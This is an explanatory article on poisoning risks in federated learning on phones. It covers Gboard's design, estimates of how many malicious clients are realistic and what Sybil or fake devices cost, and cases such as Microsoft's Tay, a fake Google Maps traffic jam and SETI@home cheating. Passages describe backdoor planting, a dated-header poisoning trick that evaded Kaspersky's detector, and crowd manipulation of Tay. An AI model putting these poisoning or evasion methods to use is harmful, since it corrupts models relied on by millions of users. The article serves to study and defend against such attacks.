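# Pranksters and malicious users in federated learning on consumer devices

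## How does federated learning work, and what can the operator see?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and returns an update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). The server combines the updates into a new model and repeats the process. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name and its standard algorithm. The researchers, who worked at Google, had phones in mind, because people's messages and photographs would make excellent training data but are often too private or too bulky to collect.

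One of their two examples was a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard, and this became the standard case. Google adopted federated learning early for its keyboard app, Gboard, and its engineers have described the system in some detail. Apple has used the method for its own keyboard and for speech recognition in Siri.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the usual reference survey, divides each round into five steps. First, the server picks some of the clients available at that moment. For Gboard, these are phones that are charging, on Wi-Fi and idle, according to Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*. Second, the chosen phones download the current model and a training program. Third, each phone runs the program on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient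 descent, which adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the model's errors on a small batch of examples, then repeats this with the next batch. Fourth, the server collects the updates and averages them. Fifth, it adds the average to the old model. A typical model needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a production system in which 6 to 10 per cent of phones dropped out of an average round because of a computing error, a lost connection or an owner picking up the phone. The server therefore invited 130 per cent of the target number of phones and ignored the stragglers.

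The averaging step has a formula, federated averaging. Let w be the model's parameters before the round, dₖ the number of examples on which client k trained, and Δₖ that client's update. Then

w(new) = w + (d₁Δ₁ + d₂Δ₂ + … + dₙΔₙ) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

so a client with sixty examples counts six times as much as a client with ten.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 0.50, and three clients train it. Ana's phone holds 10 examples, and training on them moves the parameter to 0.60, an update of +0.10. Ben's phone holds 30 examples and returns +0.04. Carla's holds 60 and returns −0.05. Weighted by number of examples, the updates sum to 1.0 + 1.2 − 3.0 = −0.8. Dividing by the 100 examples gives −0.008, so the new value is 0.492. The parameter falls even though two of the three phones pushed it up, because Carla's phone holds more examples than the other two combined. With equal weights,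 the average update would have been +0.03 and the new value 0.53.

Each phone reports its own example count along with its update, and the server has nothing to check either one against.

The server combines updates using a formula called the aggregation rule. The simplest rule is plain averaging, which operators adjust. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) multiply the average update by a learning rate that the server sets, so the model can move by more or less than the average. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Gboard's engineers (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave every phone in a round equal weight and scaled down any update whose overall size exceeded a limit, a step called norm bounding or clipping. They also added random noise to the total, which together with the limit provides differential privacy,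 a mathematical guarantee that the finished model would have come out much the same without any one person's data.

### Phones and institutions

The same algorithm runs in two very different settings, which Avent and colleagues named cross-device and cross-silo.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands to billions | Usually 2 to 100 |
| Share chosen per round | A very small one, typically 50 to 5,000 devices out of a million or more | Up to all of them |
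| Who they are | Owners of phones and other consumer devices, unknown to the operator | Named organisations such as hospitals and banks, or one company's data centres |
| What binds them | A setting that the owner can switch off | Contracts |

Cross-silo and cross-device projects differ most obviously in scale, but whether the operator can identify clients is at least as important here. A hospital in a cross-silo project has a name and takes part in round after round, and the operator can contact it if its updates look odd. Shejwalkar and colleagues think manipulated updates are unlikely to be a major risk in this setting, because the clients are bound by contracts and professionals maintain their software. A phone in a cross-device project may take part only once. According to Avent and colleagues, the server in this setting typically cannot address clients individually. If it cannot tell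 clients apart, it cannot keep a record of which ones have been reliable.

### Gboard

Gboard's small language models suggest the next word or the rest of a phrase, and re-rank candidate words as the user types. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that billions of people use the keyboard and that every language model Gboard trains on its users' data is now trained using federated learning with differential privacy. Federated learning is on by default on Android.

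Google trains a separate model for each language and region, so far fewer people shape any one model. Xu and colleagues estimated that each of their 2023 models had a population of 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices. They aimed for at least 6,500 phones per round, or between 0.04 and 0.8 per cent of the population. The models are tiny by current standards, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of participating phones, for a Japanese model. Over 38 days the servers detected 35.5 million phones that were at some point charging, on Wi-Fi and had enough battery. Training ran for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones and used 8.5 million different phones (24 per cent), each contributing a little more than twice on average. Another 20.5 million were never invited, and the remaining 6.5 million were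 invited at least once but never finished the work.

Those figures describe what Daly and colleagues already call the old system. Google has since put a new one into production for Gboard, in which the phone no longer computes an update. Instead, it encrypts and uploads the training examples themselves, and Google's servers train the model inside trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner, but outsiders can verify what program is running in them.

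Before uploading data, the phone checks that a public log lists the software of the key service and the exact programs that may process the data. The key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware, releases decryption keys only to those programs, and the keys expire after a set time. For the Japanese model, the new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them for training. An English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with it as before.

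Whether this is still federated learning depends on the definition. The definition in the 2019 survey required that each client's raw data stay where it is, "not exchanged or transferred". In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) proposed dropping that condition and defining the method by clients' control over their data and over the programs that may use it. For anyone worried about hostile participants, who computes the update matters more than the label. In the old arrangement, a phone in its owner's possession computes it, while in the new one Google's program does so from whatever examples the phone supplied. Shejwalkar and colleagues, and the attacks they survey, assume the old arrangement.

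### What the operator can see

The operator cannot look at the local data in either system. In the old one, the examples never leave the phone, and engineers test on substitutes such as text from Wikipedia. In the new one, Google holds the examples in encrypted form and can see which uploads go into which round, but not what is in them. That protection depends on the hardware, and Gascón and Raykova (2026) acknowledge in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly find ways to extract secrets from sealed processors through indirect traces and will probably find more.

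In the old system, single updates do reach the server, and they can reveal a good deal. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, explained the simplest leak. Many language models have parameters that belong to one word of the vocabulary and change only if the user typed that word, so the list of changed parameters reveals which words were typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed that the danger was practical by using Gboard's own next-word model to recover, highly accurately, the words a user had typed, and largely their order.

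Google's first protection is an internal policy for handling updates. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that adds updates together immediately, keeps no log of individual updates and gives nobody access to them. Engineers see the model only after the round's updates have been added. The public still has to trust the service to follow this policy. The second protection, secure aggregation, requires less trust because it uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates.

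The three phones from the earlier example show how the masking works. Their weighted updates were +1.0, +1.2 and −3.0. Before sending them, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 7, Ana and Carla on 2, and Ben and Carla on 4. Ana's phone sends 1.0 + 7 + 2 = 10.0, Ben's sends 1.2 − 7 + 4 = −1.8, and Carla's sends −3.0 − 2 − 4 = −9.0. None of these numbers reveals anything useful, yet they add up to −0.8, the same total as before, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. The phones can hide their example counts in the same way. The real protocol draws a fresh random number for every parameter and uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed value, so a masked update looks like noise. It also has a recovery step for phones that drop out halfway and leave their masks uncancelled.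 The 2016 design tolerates the loss of up to a third of the phones.

With secure aggregation, the operator can learn that somebody in the round typed a certain word, but not who. The operator also cannot pick out a strange update and discard it. Even norm bounding happens on the phone, before the update is masked, so the operator cannot confirm that it took place.

Google used secure aggregation for only two of the more than twenty Gboard language models that Xu and colleagues reported in 2023. Gascón and Raykova attribute its limited use to the requirement that phones stay online through several exchanges with the server. The 2019 system was also limited by the server's work, which grew with the square of the number of phones. Google therefore applied the protocol to groups of a few hundred phones, then added up the groups' totals without secure aggregation.

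The operator also does not know whose phones are taking part. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted people to take part anonymously, so they could not require a login. They relied instead on attestation, in which a device proves that it is genuine and runs unmodified software. Zhang and colleagues write that by 2023 the proof contained no device identifier, and that the service discarded it, along with the phone's network address, before aggregation. An engineer who finds that a round has gone badly therefore has no list of the phones that took part.

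The operator can examine the model's parameters after each round, measure its accuracy on other phones, and test a finished model on some users before releasing it to the rest. It also receives technical reports on things like phone types and error rates. Apart from these reports, it can judge contributions only by their combined effect on the model.

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data or the updates that go into it. People may do this with their own devices or with devices they have taken over.

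## Why does a very large population make malicious participants likely?

The chance that a population contains at least one malicious client rises steeply with its size, but the percentage of clients that are malicious, called the compromised share, need not change. People often conflate the two when they argue about poisoning.

Suppose that one person in a million would misbehave. A billion users would then include about 1,000 such people, while a group of 50 would have about a one in 20,000 chance of including any. The expected share is the same in both groups. A population is more likely than not to include at least one such person once it exceeds about 693,000 people. The smallest population that Xu and colleagues estimated for a Gboard model, 0.8 million devices, is above that threshold.

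Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, argued that nobody can guarantee that every participant is honest when there are millions. Bouacida and Mohapatra (2021), in *Vulnerabilities in Federated Learning*, make the same claim about thousands of personal devices. Both claims are true, but a malicious participant can be impossible to rule out and still be unlikely. With thousands of devices, the likelihood depends on how common misbehaviour is. Among 5,000 phones, the chance of at least one malicious owner is only 0.5 per cent if one owner in a million misbehaves, but over 99 per cent if one in a thousand does.

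### The chance of drawing one in a round

A malicious client can do nothing to the model until the server picks it. If a share p of clients is malicious and the server picks n of them at random, each pick is honest with probability 1 − p, and all n are honest with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one malicious client in the round is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious and each round selects 50 clients at random, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is about 0.5 per cent. Over 1,000 rounds, or 50,000 selections, the chance of selecting at least one rises to about 99 per cent. With 5,000 clients per round, the chance is 39 per cent in a single round.

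| Compromised share | 50 clients, 1 round | 50 clients, 1,000 rounds | 5,000 clients, 1 round | 5,000 clients, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.005% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.3% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | Almost 100% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

Gboard's rounds are larger still, with 6,500 phones in each. If 0.01 per cent of phones were compromised, 48 per cent of rounds would include at least one malicious phone. Over the 3,000 rounds of the Japanese model described earlier, about 1,950 of the 19.5 million contributions would be malicious.

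Larger rounds are more likely to include malicious clients, but each client has less influence on the result. If all clients have equal weight, one phone contributes 1/50 of the average in a round of 50 and 1/6,500 in a Gboard round. When Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round, it made no noticeable difference to most attacks, because the expected share of malicious clients stayed the same. The exception was when the attacker could send an update of any size and the server averaged all updates unchanged. One such update was enough to stop the model learning, so larger rounds helped the attacker by making it more likely that at least one malicious client would be selected.

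A prankster with one phone, however, would probably have had no influence on the Japanese model, because fewer than a quarter of the eligible phones took part in its training. The phone's owner also cannot choose when it takes part. Many published attacks nevertheless assume a fixed number of attackers in every round, or the same attacker in several consecutive rounds. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates what this would require under random selection. If the server picks 10 clients out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four into a given round. A particular client has a one-in-100,000 chance of being selected five times in a row.

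On Gboard, a phone cannot take part in consecutive rounds because a timer on the phone makes it wait before rejoining. For the Spanish model that Xu and colleagues describe, a 24-hour wait kept each phone's appearances at least 313 rounds apart.

### Campaigns and Sybil attacks

The formula holds only if the picks are independent, and on a real system they are not quite independent. Phones become available when their owners plug them in, so the pool changes with the time of day, and the timer removes recent participants from it. As a result, some rounds have several malicious phones and many have none, but the average per round stays the same if malicious phones are available as often as others.

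A bigger problem is that people do not decide to misbehave independently. The 1,000 offenders among a billion users are harmless partly because they are scattered across many languages and models. If a campaign brought together 1,000 people who all type in a language with 0.8 million participating devices, they would make up 0.125 per cent of that population, 1,250 times their share when scattered. An average round of 6,500 would then include about eight of them.

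One person can also pose as many participants, which is called a Sybil attack. Someone who added 10,000 invented phones to a population of a million would control about 1 per cent of it, so the number of dishonest clients could no longer be inferred from the number of dishonest people. In general, an attacker who wants a share s of a system with N honest clients needs sN / (1 − s) false ones. For a 10 per cent share of a system with 1,000 honest clients, the attacker needs about 111.

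Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, tested this on a small scale, with five Sybils joining ten honest clients that were training a model to recognise handwritten digits. The server trained until the model stopped changing, so the Sybils could keep training from ever finishing. An aggregation rule that discarded the two most unusual updates in each round did not help, since there were five Sybils. Such rules work only if the number of malicious clients stays below some limit, and someone who can create clients at will can exceed it. Fung and colleagues assumed, however, that the system had no way to verify accounts or devices, or that the attacker could get around it. They also gave the attacker a third of all clients, which took only five Sybils in this test but would take 400,000 against 0.8 million honest phones.

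### How often do people supply false data?

The calculations above assume a rate of misbehaviour. Online surveys provide some evidence of what that rate might be, because they also collect data from strangers whose honesty is hard to check.

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) drew on more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. It found that about 4 to 7 per cent of respondents were bogus in the opt-in polls, depending on the source. These polls recruit people through advertising and similar means and often pay them. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 American adults four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent said that they had visited the International Space Station, 9 per cent that they had received payments from a government agency that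 closed in 1920, 8 per cent that they had served on a rare class of icebreaker, and 6 per cent that they used a social network that Pew had made up. Altogether, 18 per cent said yes to at least one question.

These people were probably not joking. Mercer describes bogus respondents as people who want to finish quickly and collect a reward. Saying yes can also make a person look eligible for more surveys. The share of bogus respondents depends heavily on how researchers recruit people. In an earlier Pew comparison, 8 per cent of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, mostly about uncommon things, compared with 1 to 2 per cent of people on randomly sampled panels.

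False answers also cluster in particular demographic groups. In another opt-in survey, Pew Research Center found that 12 per cent of respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24 per cent of those who said they were Hispanic, against 2 per cent of the others. Pew suspects that many bogus respondents lie about their age and ethnicity too. This can seriously distort the results for a single group. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a poll in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth, a result that made international news but was almost certainly wrong.

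The 18 per cent figure from the surveys cannot be assumed to hold for phones. Google does not pay people to type on Gboard, and they have good reason to type what they mean, since they are usually writing to somebody. Filling a phone with nonsense takes more effort than ticking a box, and the person who does it never learns whether the server picked the phone. But the people caught in the surveys were mostly rushing to get paid, and a keyboard may attract people with other motives, such as amusement or a grudge against the company.

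Vandalism on Wikipedia is closer to a prank in motive, since nobody pays the vandals and people can edit without registering. But the share of edits that are vandalism is not a good estimate of the share of people who would be malicious, because one vandal can make many edits and the much larger number of people who only read the site are not counted. In Gboard, every user whose phone qualifies is a potential participant by default. Vandals also see the result on the page immediately, which is presumably much of the fun.

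Such rates are uncertain even in surveys, where researchers can read every answer. Mercer ran three screening methods on the same respondents. Trap questions flagged 18 per cent, a commercial screening service flagged 48 per cent, and a check against voter records removed 64 per cent, most of them genuine people who had declined to give a name and address. A federated operator cannot read the data, which makes the rate much harder to estimate.

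### The dispute over realistic shares

Researchers have no measured rate of malicious clients, so they assume one, and their assumptions differ by a factor of thousands. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, surveyed earlier studies of untargeted attacks, which aim to make a model worse in general. These studies typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and made 20 to 50 per cent of them malicious. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for much lower ceilings, which depend on how the attack works. They allow at most 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning, in which the attacker feeds false data to an unmodified app, which then computes its update in the normal way. They allow at most 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, in which the attacker takes over the software and sends an update of their own making. In *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*,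 a talk about the same work, Houmansadr called the data poisoners "naïve but many" and the model poisoners "sophisticated but few".

High shares of malicious clients remain common in the literature. *FIDELIS*, a 2025 paper on a defence, made 25 per cent of 50 to 150 clients malicious in one experiment and up to 45 per cent in another, which is typical of work at this scale. *XFED* (2026) used a more realistic 10,000 clients, with 1 per cent of them picked in each round, but still set the malicious share at between 1 and 30 per cent. Chen and colleagues reject 20 to 50 per cent as implausible and settle on 1 to 10 per cent, which is still at least ten times the 2021 ceilings. Their simulation had 100 clients, so it could not represent a share between zero and 1 per cent.

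The case for low ceilings is mainly about money. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of them would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap device at about $25, which makes the hardware alone cost $6.25 billion. That comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because an attacker needs only a share of the phones behind one language's model. The sums look different at that scale:

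| Compromised share | 0.8 million devices (smallest 2023 Gboard population) | 16.6 million devices (largest) | 1 billion devices (all of Gboard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80 devices, $2,000 | 1,660 devices, $41,500 | 100,000 devices, $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 800 devices, $20,000 | 16,600 devices, $415,000 | 1 million devices, $25 million |
| 25% | 200,000 devices, $5 million | 4.15 million devices, about $104 million | 250 million devices, $6.25 billion |

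Almost everyone would still be unable to afford control of a quarter of the clients, but controlling 0.01 per cent of a small population costs about as much as a good laptop, excluding labour.

Compromising many phones takes a lot of work. For model poisoning, the attacker must root each phone, gaining full control of its operating system. Alternatively, the attacker can rent a botnet, a network of devices that criminals already control, or build one by getting malicious code into a popular app. The attacker must then keep the phones from being caught by Android's malware scanner and abuse checks. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that the attacker may need skilled engineers to keep up with changes to the app and its training tasks, and that a team with such access to people's phones could make money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud instead. They think an insider at the app's maker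 is a more plausible route to double-digit shares, but such a person could probably control the server as well and would have little need for the phones.

Cao and Gong (2022) accept in *MPAF* that taking over large numbers of real phones is too expensive, but argue that an attacker can use fake ones instead. Free software can imitate an Android phone on an ordinary computer, and one computer can run many copies, all under the attacker's full control. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) give an example in *Fake or Compromised?* in which 100 fake clients cost $100 and 100 compromised ones cost $10,000. The example concerns devices such as traffic cameras, which they assume cost $1 each to take over through a botnet. The hundredfold gap comes entirely from a further assumption that only one camera in 100 runs the app under attack, so the gap would be smaller for an app as common as Gboard.

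Fake phones matter only if they can join the system. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps them out, and say that a company which cannot do so should improve its attestation before it uses federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that Gboard and Siri are well enough protected against large numbers of fake clients, but warn that apps built on other companies' code may not be. The low ceilings on malicious participants therefore apply to well-defended systems, and a smaller company cannot simply assume that they hold for its own.

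Cao and Gong also object that security is about the worst case, such as the server picking a malicious client near the end of training, when there is no time left to repair the damage. They concede that this is improbable when few clients are malicious. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, the last ten rounds include a malicious client about 5 per cent of the time. With Gboard's 6,500 per round, the figure is over 99 per cent, so the model's safety depends on how little a single phone can change it. In a simulation by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, even 0.01 per cent of participants were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs.

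The ceilings are expert judgements, which Shejwalkar and colleagues took from earlier surveys of the field and discussions among specialists. Neither they nor their critics counted malicious clients in a running system. Shejwalkar and colleagues' cost argument is convincing for anyone who has to acquire thousands of phones, but it doesn't apply to people who use the phone they already own. For them, the 0.1 per cent ceiling amounts to a guess that no more than one owner in 1,000 would bother. That seems generous for scattered pranks, but in a population of 0.8 million it allows for only 800 people, and a campaign that caught on in a single language could exceed that.

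## What have pranksters done to other systems that learn from the public?

There appears to be no well-documented case of anyone poisoning a federated system in real use. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives three examples of real poisoning in its guide to attacks on machine learning: a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service. None used federated learning. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) presents cases from healthcare, finance, connected devices and self-driving vehicles. According to its abstract, each case draws on documented incidents, academic research or industry reports, so some may be laboratory work. The abstract names no incident.

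### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

According to NIST, attacks that make a model worse in general usually show up in its ordinary performance figures because they do a lot of damage. A small loss is easier to miss. If poisoning lowered a keyboard's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, users would get one fewer correct suggestion in every 1,000. Nobody would notice that while typing, and engineers who saw it could attribute it to a change in what people write about.

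Outsiders would probably not hear about a large attack either. The operator tests a model before releasing it and can discard a bad one, and few companies would announce doing so. The public would learn only of an attack that passed the tests and then had conspicuous effects.

An attacker can pass the tests. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how engineers at the security company Kaspersky poisoned their own DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails for a second scan. The network learns from the verdicts that Kaspersky's spam filter gives to customers' mail. The engineers imagined an attacker who wanted the network to hold back a rival firm's mail. The attacker could send obvious spam with technical headers that imitated the rival's. The filter would label these emails as spam, and the network would learn to associate the headers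 with spam.

To simulate this, the engineers mixed forged headers into the training data. Once the forgeries exceeded 5 per cent of the data, the network had a strong tendency to quarantine the rival's genuine mail. Yet its precision (the share of mail it flagged as spam that really was spam) and its recall (the share of all spam that it caught) hardly changed, because one firm's mail is a tiny part of the total.

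The engineers thought their monitoring would probably pick up 5 million forged emails, or 5 per cent of 100 million. But when they put a particular date in the forged headers, 0.1 per cent was enough to affect the rival's mail on that date. When the date was a year ahead, even a statistical comparison they had devised to catch such attacks found nothing. A federated operator has only the tests, because it can't audit its training data as Kaspersky could audit its headers and verdicts.

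Many operators may not be looking for attacks. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities, some built only for simulations. They found no security guarantee against poisoning for 11 of the 14. They conclude that the security of federated learning in practice is still poorly understood.

Another possibility is that pranksters have left federated systems alone. They have attacked many other systems that rely on public contributions, for reasons ranging from amusement to money.

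### Amusement: Microsoft's Tay

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a teenage girl and learned from its conversations in real time. A few hours later, somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Users also exploited a "repeat after me" function to make Tay repeat their words.

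Tay was soon praising Hitler and calling feminism a disease. Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets, but when this was not enough, the company took Tay offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a case study from the University of Texas. BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and that its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised.

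The attack took no technical skill, since anyone with a Twitter account could send Tay a message. Tay could repeat a sentence on command without learning anything, so some of the most notorious tweets may have been the result of a feature Microsoft chose badly, not of poisoning. NIST counts the attack as poisoning because users' messages also changed how Tay behaved afterwards. It is hard to tell how many of the tweets were repeated on command and how many came from something Tay had learned.

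### Protest: a false traffic jam and a flood of bad ratings

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video of a prank on Google Maps, which estimates traffic from the positions and speeds of phones. He loaded 99 second-hand phones, each with its own SIM card and using Google Maps for navigation, into a handcart and had someone pull it through Berlin, including past Google's office. The app showed empty streets in red, as if they were congested, which could have led it to reroute drivers.

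According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the fake jam disappeared from the map if the cart stopped or if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed. A plain average of 99 slow phones and one fast one would still have been slow, so Google was presumably using a more selective method, such as giving more weight to the fastest traffic on the road.

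Google joked in reply, "Whether via car or cart or camel, we love seeing creative uses". It did not contact Weckert directly, according to a later Android Authority article. Weckert said the work was about how small, simple hacks can break complex systems. The organisers of the Japan Media Arts Festival's 24th Art Division Social Impact Award described the work as a combination of performance and social activism. Weckert needed patience and money for the phones, but did not have to alter any software.

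The other possible protest took even less effort. Google's Elie Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that in 2017 a group of 4chan users tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein does not give their reason or say whether they succeeded. Hostility to CNN seems a likely motive, though some may have joined in for fun.

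An app store averages ratings much as federated learning averages updates from devices. Suppose an app has 100,000 ratings with an average of 4.0. Another 5,000 one-star ratings would lower the average to 3.86. Lowering it that far takes thousands of people because no rating can be lower than one star. If the store accepted any number, one person could do the same damage with a single rating of about −14,300. Norm bounding in federated learning similarly limits how far a single update can move the average.

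### Status: SETI@home

Of these cases, SETI@home worked most like federated learning. It searched radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. From 1999 its server sent small pieces of data, called work units, to volunteers' home computers, which analysed them and sent back the results. At its peak the project had about a million active participants. As in federated learning, the organisers had to rely on computations by strangers' machines.

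Some SETI@home volunteers claimed credit for work their computers had not done by tampering with the data file or hacking the program's settings. Both methods took more skill than sending a rude tweet. The cheats earned no money, but wanted to climb the project's published ranking of the volunteers who had processed the most data. Chief scientist Dan Werthimer told Britt and Lloyd (2001), in *SETI@home Hacked, Crypto-Jocks to the Rescue*, that they wanted to "get their name in the lights".

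The project's staff gave different impressions of how much the cheating mattered. Werthimer called the cheats a "minor nuisance" and said they had not compromised any of the science. But project coordinator David Anderson told Biersdorfer, for *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (2001), that in some months half of the project's resources had gone into catching them, although fewer than 1 per cent of work units appeared to have been tampered with.

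Anderson's figure probably overstates the burden of cheating, because the same checks also caught accidental errors. *SETI@home* (2025) explains that overheated processors and faulty versions of the program also produced wrong results. The project sent each work unit to two computers and accepted the result only if they agreed. If they disagreed, it sent the unit to more computers, one at a time, until there was a consensus. This halved the project's effective computing power. Later, the project gradually exempted computers that had returned several correct results in a row from double-checking, apart from random tests, which reduced the loss to a few per cent.

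Werthimer also said that 99.99 per cent of volunteers did not cheat. That would mean one cheat in 10,000, or about 300 of the three million people who had signed up by May 2001. This equals the 0.01 per cent ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues later proposed for clients whose software an attacker controls. The match deserves little weight, because Werthimer was reassuring reporters and any such figure omits undetected cheats. A few cheats could also do disproportionate damage. If one volunteer in 10,000 cheated and together they submitted close to 1 per cent of the work units, each cheat submitted, on average, nearly 100 times as many as the average volunteer. That is plausible for people trying to top a ranking.

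SETI@home rejected the false results and cancelled the cheats' accounts, but they could open new ones. Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov, two doctoral students at Stanford, proposed that the organisers also plant markers, called ringers, in the data. A computer that did the work would find the ringers, so a result without them would expose a cheat. Anderson pointed out that a computer could do the work and still send back a false answer.

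### Money: Gmail's spam filter

Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports of its mistakes, so spammers report their own messages as "not spam". Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly did this in huge numbers, with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of these attempts worked, but describes several precautions, such as limiting how many reports count from any one user.

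A false report takes one click, but a group needs many accounts to send enough of them to matter. Bursztein describes a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. Spammers could justify the expense because mail that got past the filter earned them money, whereas a prankster would have no prospect of getting the money back.

Money can also attract people with no skill. The bogus survey respondents described earlier wanted a small reward and were not trying to influence anything. Armin Lenz, a former executive of a company that paid people for their computers' spare time, told Biersdorfer that any incentive, be it "stats, money or giveaways", would invite cheating. Some newer training networks pay their participants.

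NIST's malware case is harder to classify because the motive is not known. Somebody used a popular virus-sharing platform to submit many similar samples of one family of ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. As a result, the scanning service VirusTotal misclassified that family.

### What carries over to federated learning

In most of these attacks, people used a product in a way its makers allowed. Weckert's phones were real phones running the real app, so they would have passed attestation. Attestation would not stop somebody from typing nonsense into Gboard either.

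Weckert's prank also worked because his phones were concentrated in one place. Ninety-nine phones are a negligible share of all the phones that use Google Maps, but they were almost all the phones on an empty street. The nearest equivalent in federated learning is a model for a language with few users, but even a model like that learns from a large number of phones. If Weckert had added his 99 phones to the smallest of the 2023 Gboard populations, they would have made up 0.012 per cent of it. On average, each round would have included fewer than one of them among about 6,500 phones.

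A crowd could do better, and the attack on Tay shows that a crowd can form within hours of a single post. Keeping it together would be harder, because Gboard's users would see no results for weeks, while Tay's attackers saw them almost at once. The comparison below shows this delay for Gboard's older system.

| System | What the participants could see | What the operator could check |
|---|---|---|
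| Tay | Offensive tweets within hours | The messages and Tay's replies |
| CNN's app | Its rating on a public page | The ratings and the accounts behind them |
| Google Maps | A red street while the cart was moving | The phones' positions and speeds |
| SETI@home | Their place in the ranking | Any result, by repeating the work |
| Gmail | Whether test messages reached an inbox | The reports and the accounts behind them |
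| Gboard | Possibly a changed suggestion, weeks or months later | The combined effect of thousands of phones |

The delay matters most to people who want amusement or status, and Gboard also has no ranking for them to climb. A SETI@home cheat could submit false results all day, but a phone usually gets only a few chances to influence a Gboard model. Protesters may be more patient, but they usually want an audience. People with money at stake have the best reason to wait, although they have less to gain from manipulating a keyboard than a spam filter.

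These differences may explain why nobody has reported a prank on a federated system. But the known cases are a biased sample, because journalists write about damage they can see. Tay became famous because it misbehaved in public. If a few hundred people had made a phone keyboard slightly worse, journalists would have had no visible damage to report.

If a prank succeeded, a federated operator would have fewer ways to respond than SETI@home had. SETI@home could send the same work unit to a second computer, but no other phone could repeat a Gboard user's calculation, because no other phone holds the text that user typed. The operator also could not examine the data behind a suspicious contribution. At SETI@home, Werthimer said that if a volunteer's computer ever reported a message from aliens, "we'll just go check the data ourselves". Google could not cancel the culprits' accounts either, because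 phones take part anonymously.

The delay would deter pranksters less if the result were big enough. A campaign that got a keyboard to suggest an obscene or political phrase to everyone who typed a common word would reach millions of people, and screenshots would spread quickly. But its members would have to agree on what to type and keep typing it, which takes more organisation than filling a phone with nonsense.

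## How does a prank differ from a targeted attack?

Pranks and attacks vary in how much skill they take and in what they are meant to do, and people easily confuse these two differences. A crowd with no technical skill can try to cause one specific error, while an expert may only want to make the whole model worse.

| | Untargeted: make the model worse in general | Targeted: produce one chosen error |
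|---|---|---|
| Little skill, genuine app | A lone user types nonsense | A crowd agrees to type one false phrase |
| High skill, modified app | An expert degrades the whole model | An expert plants a backdoor |

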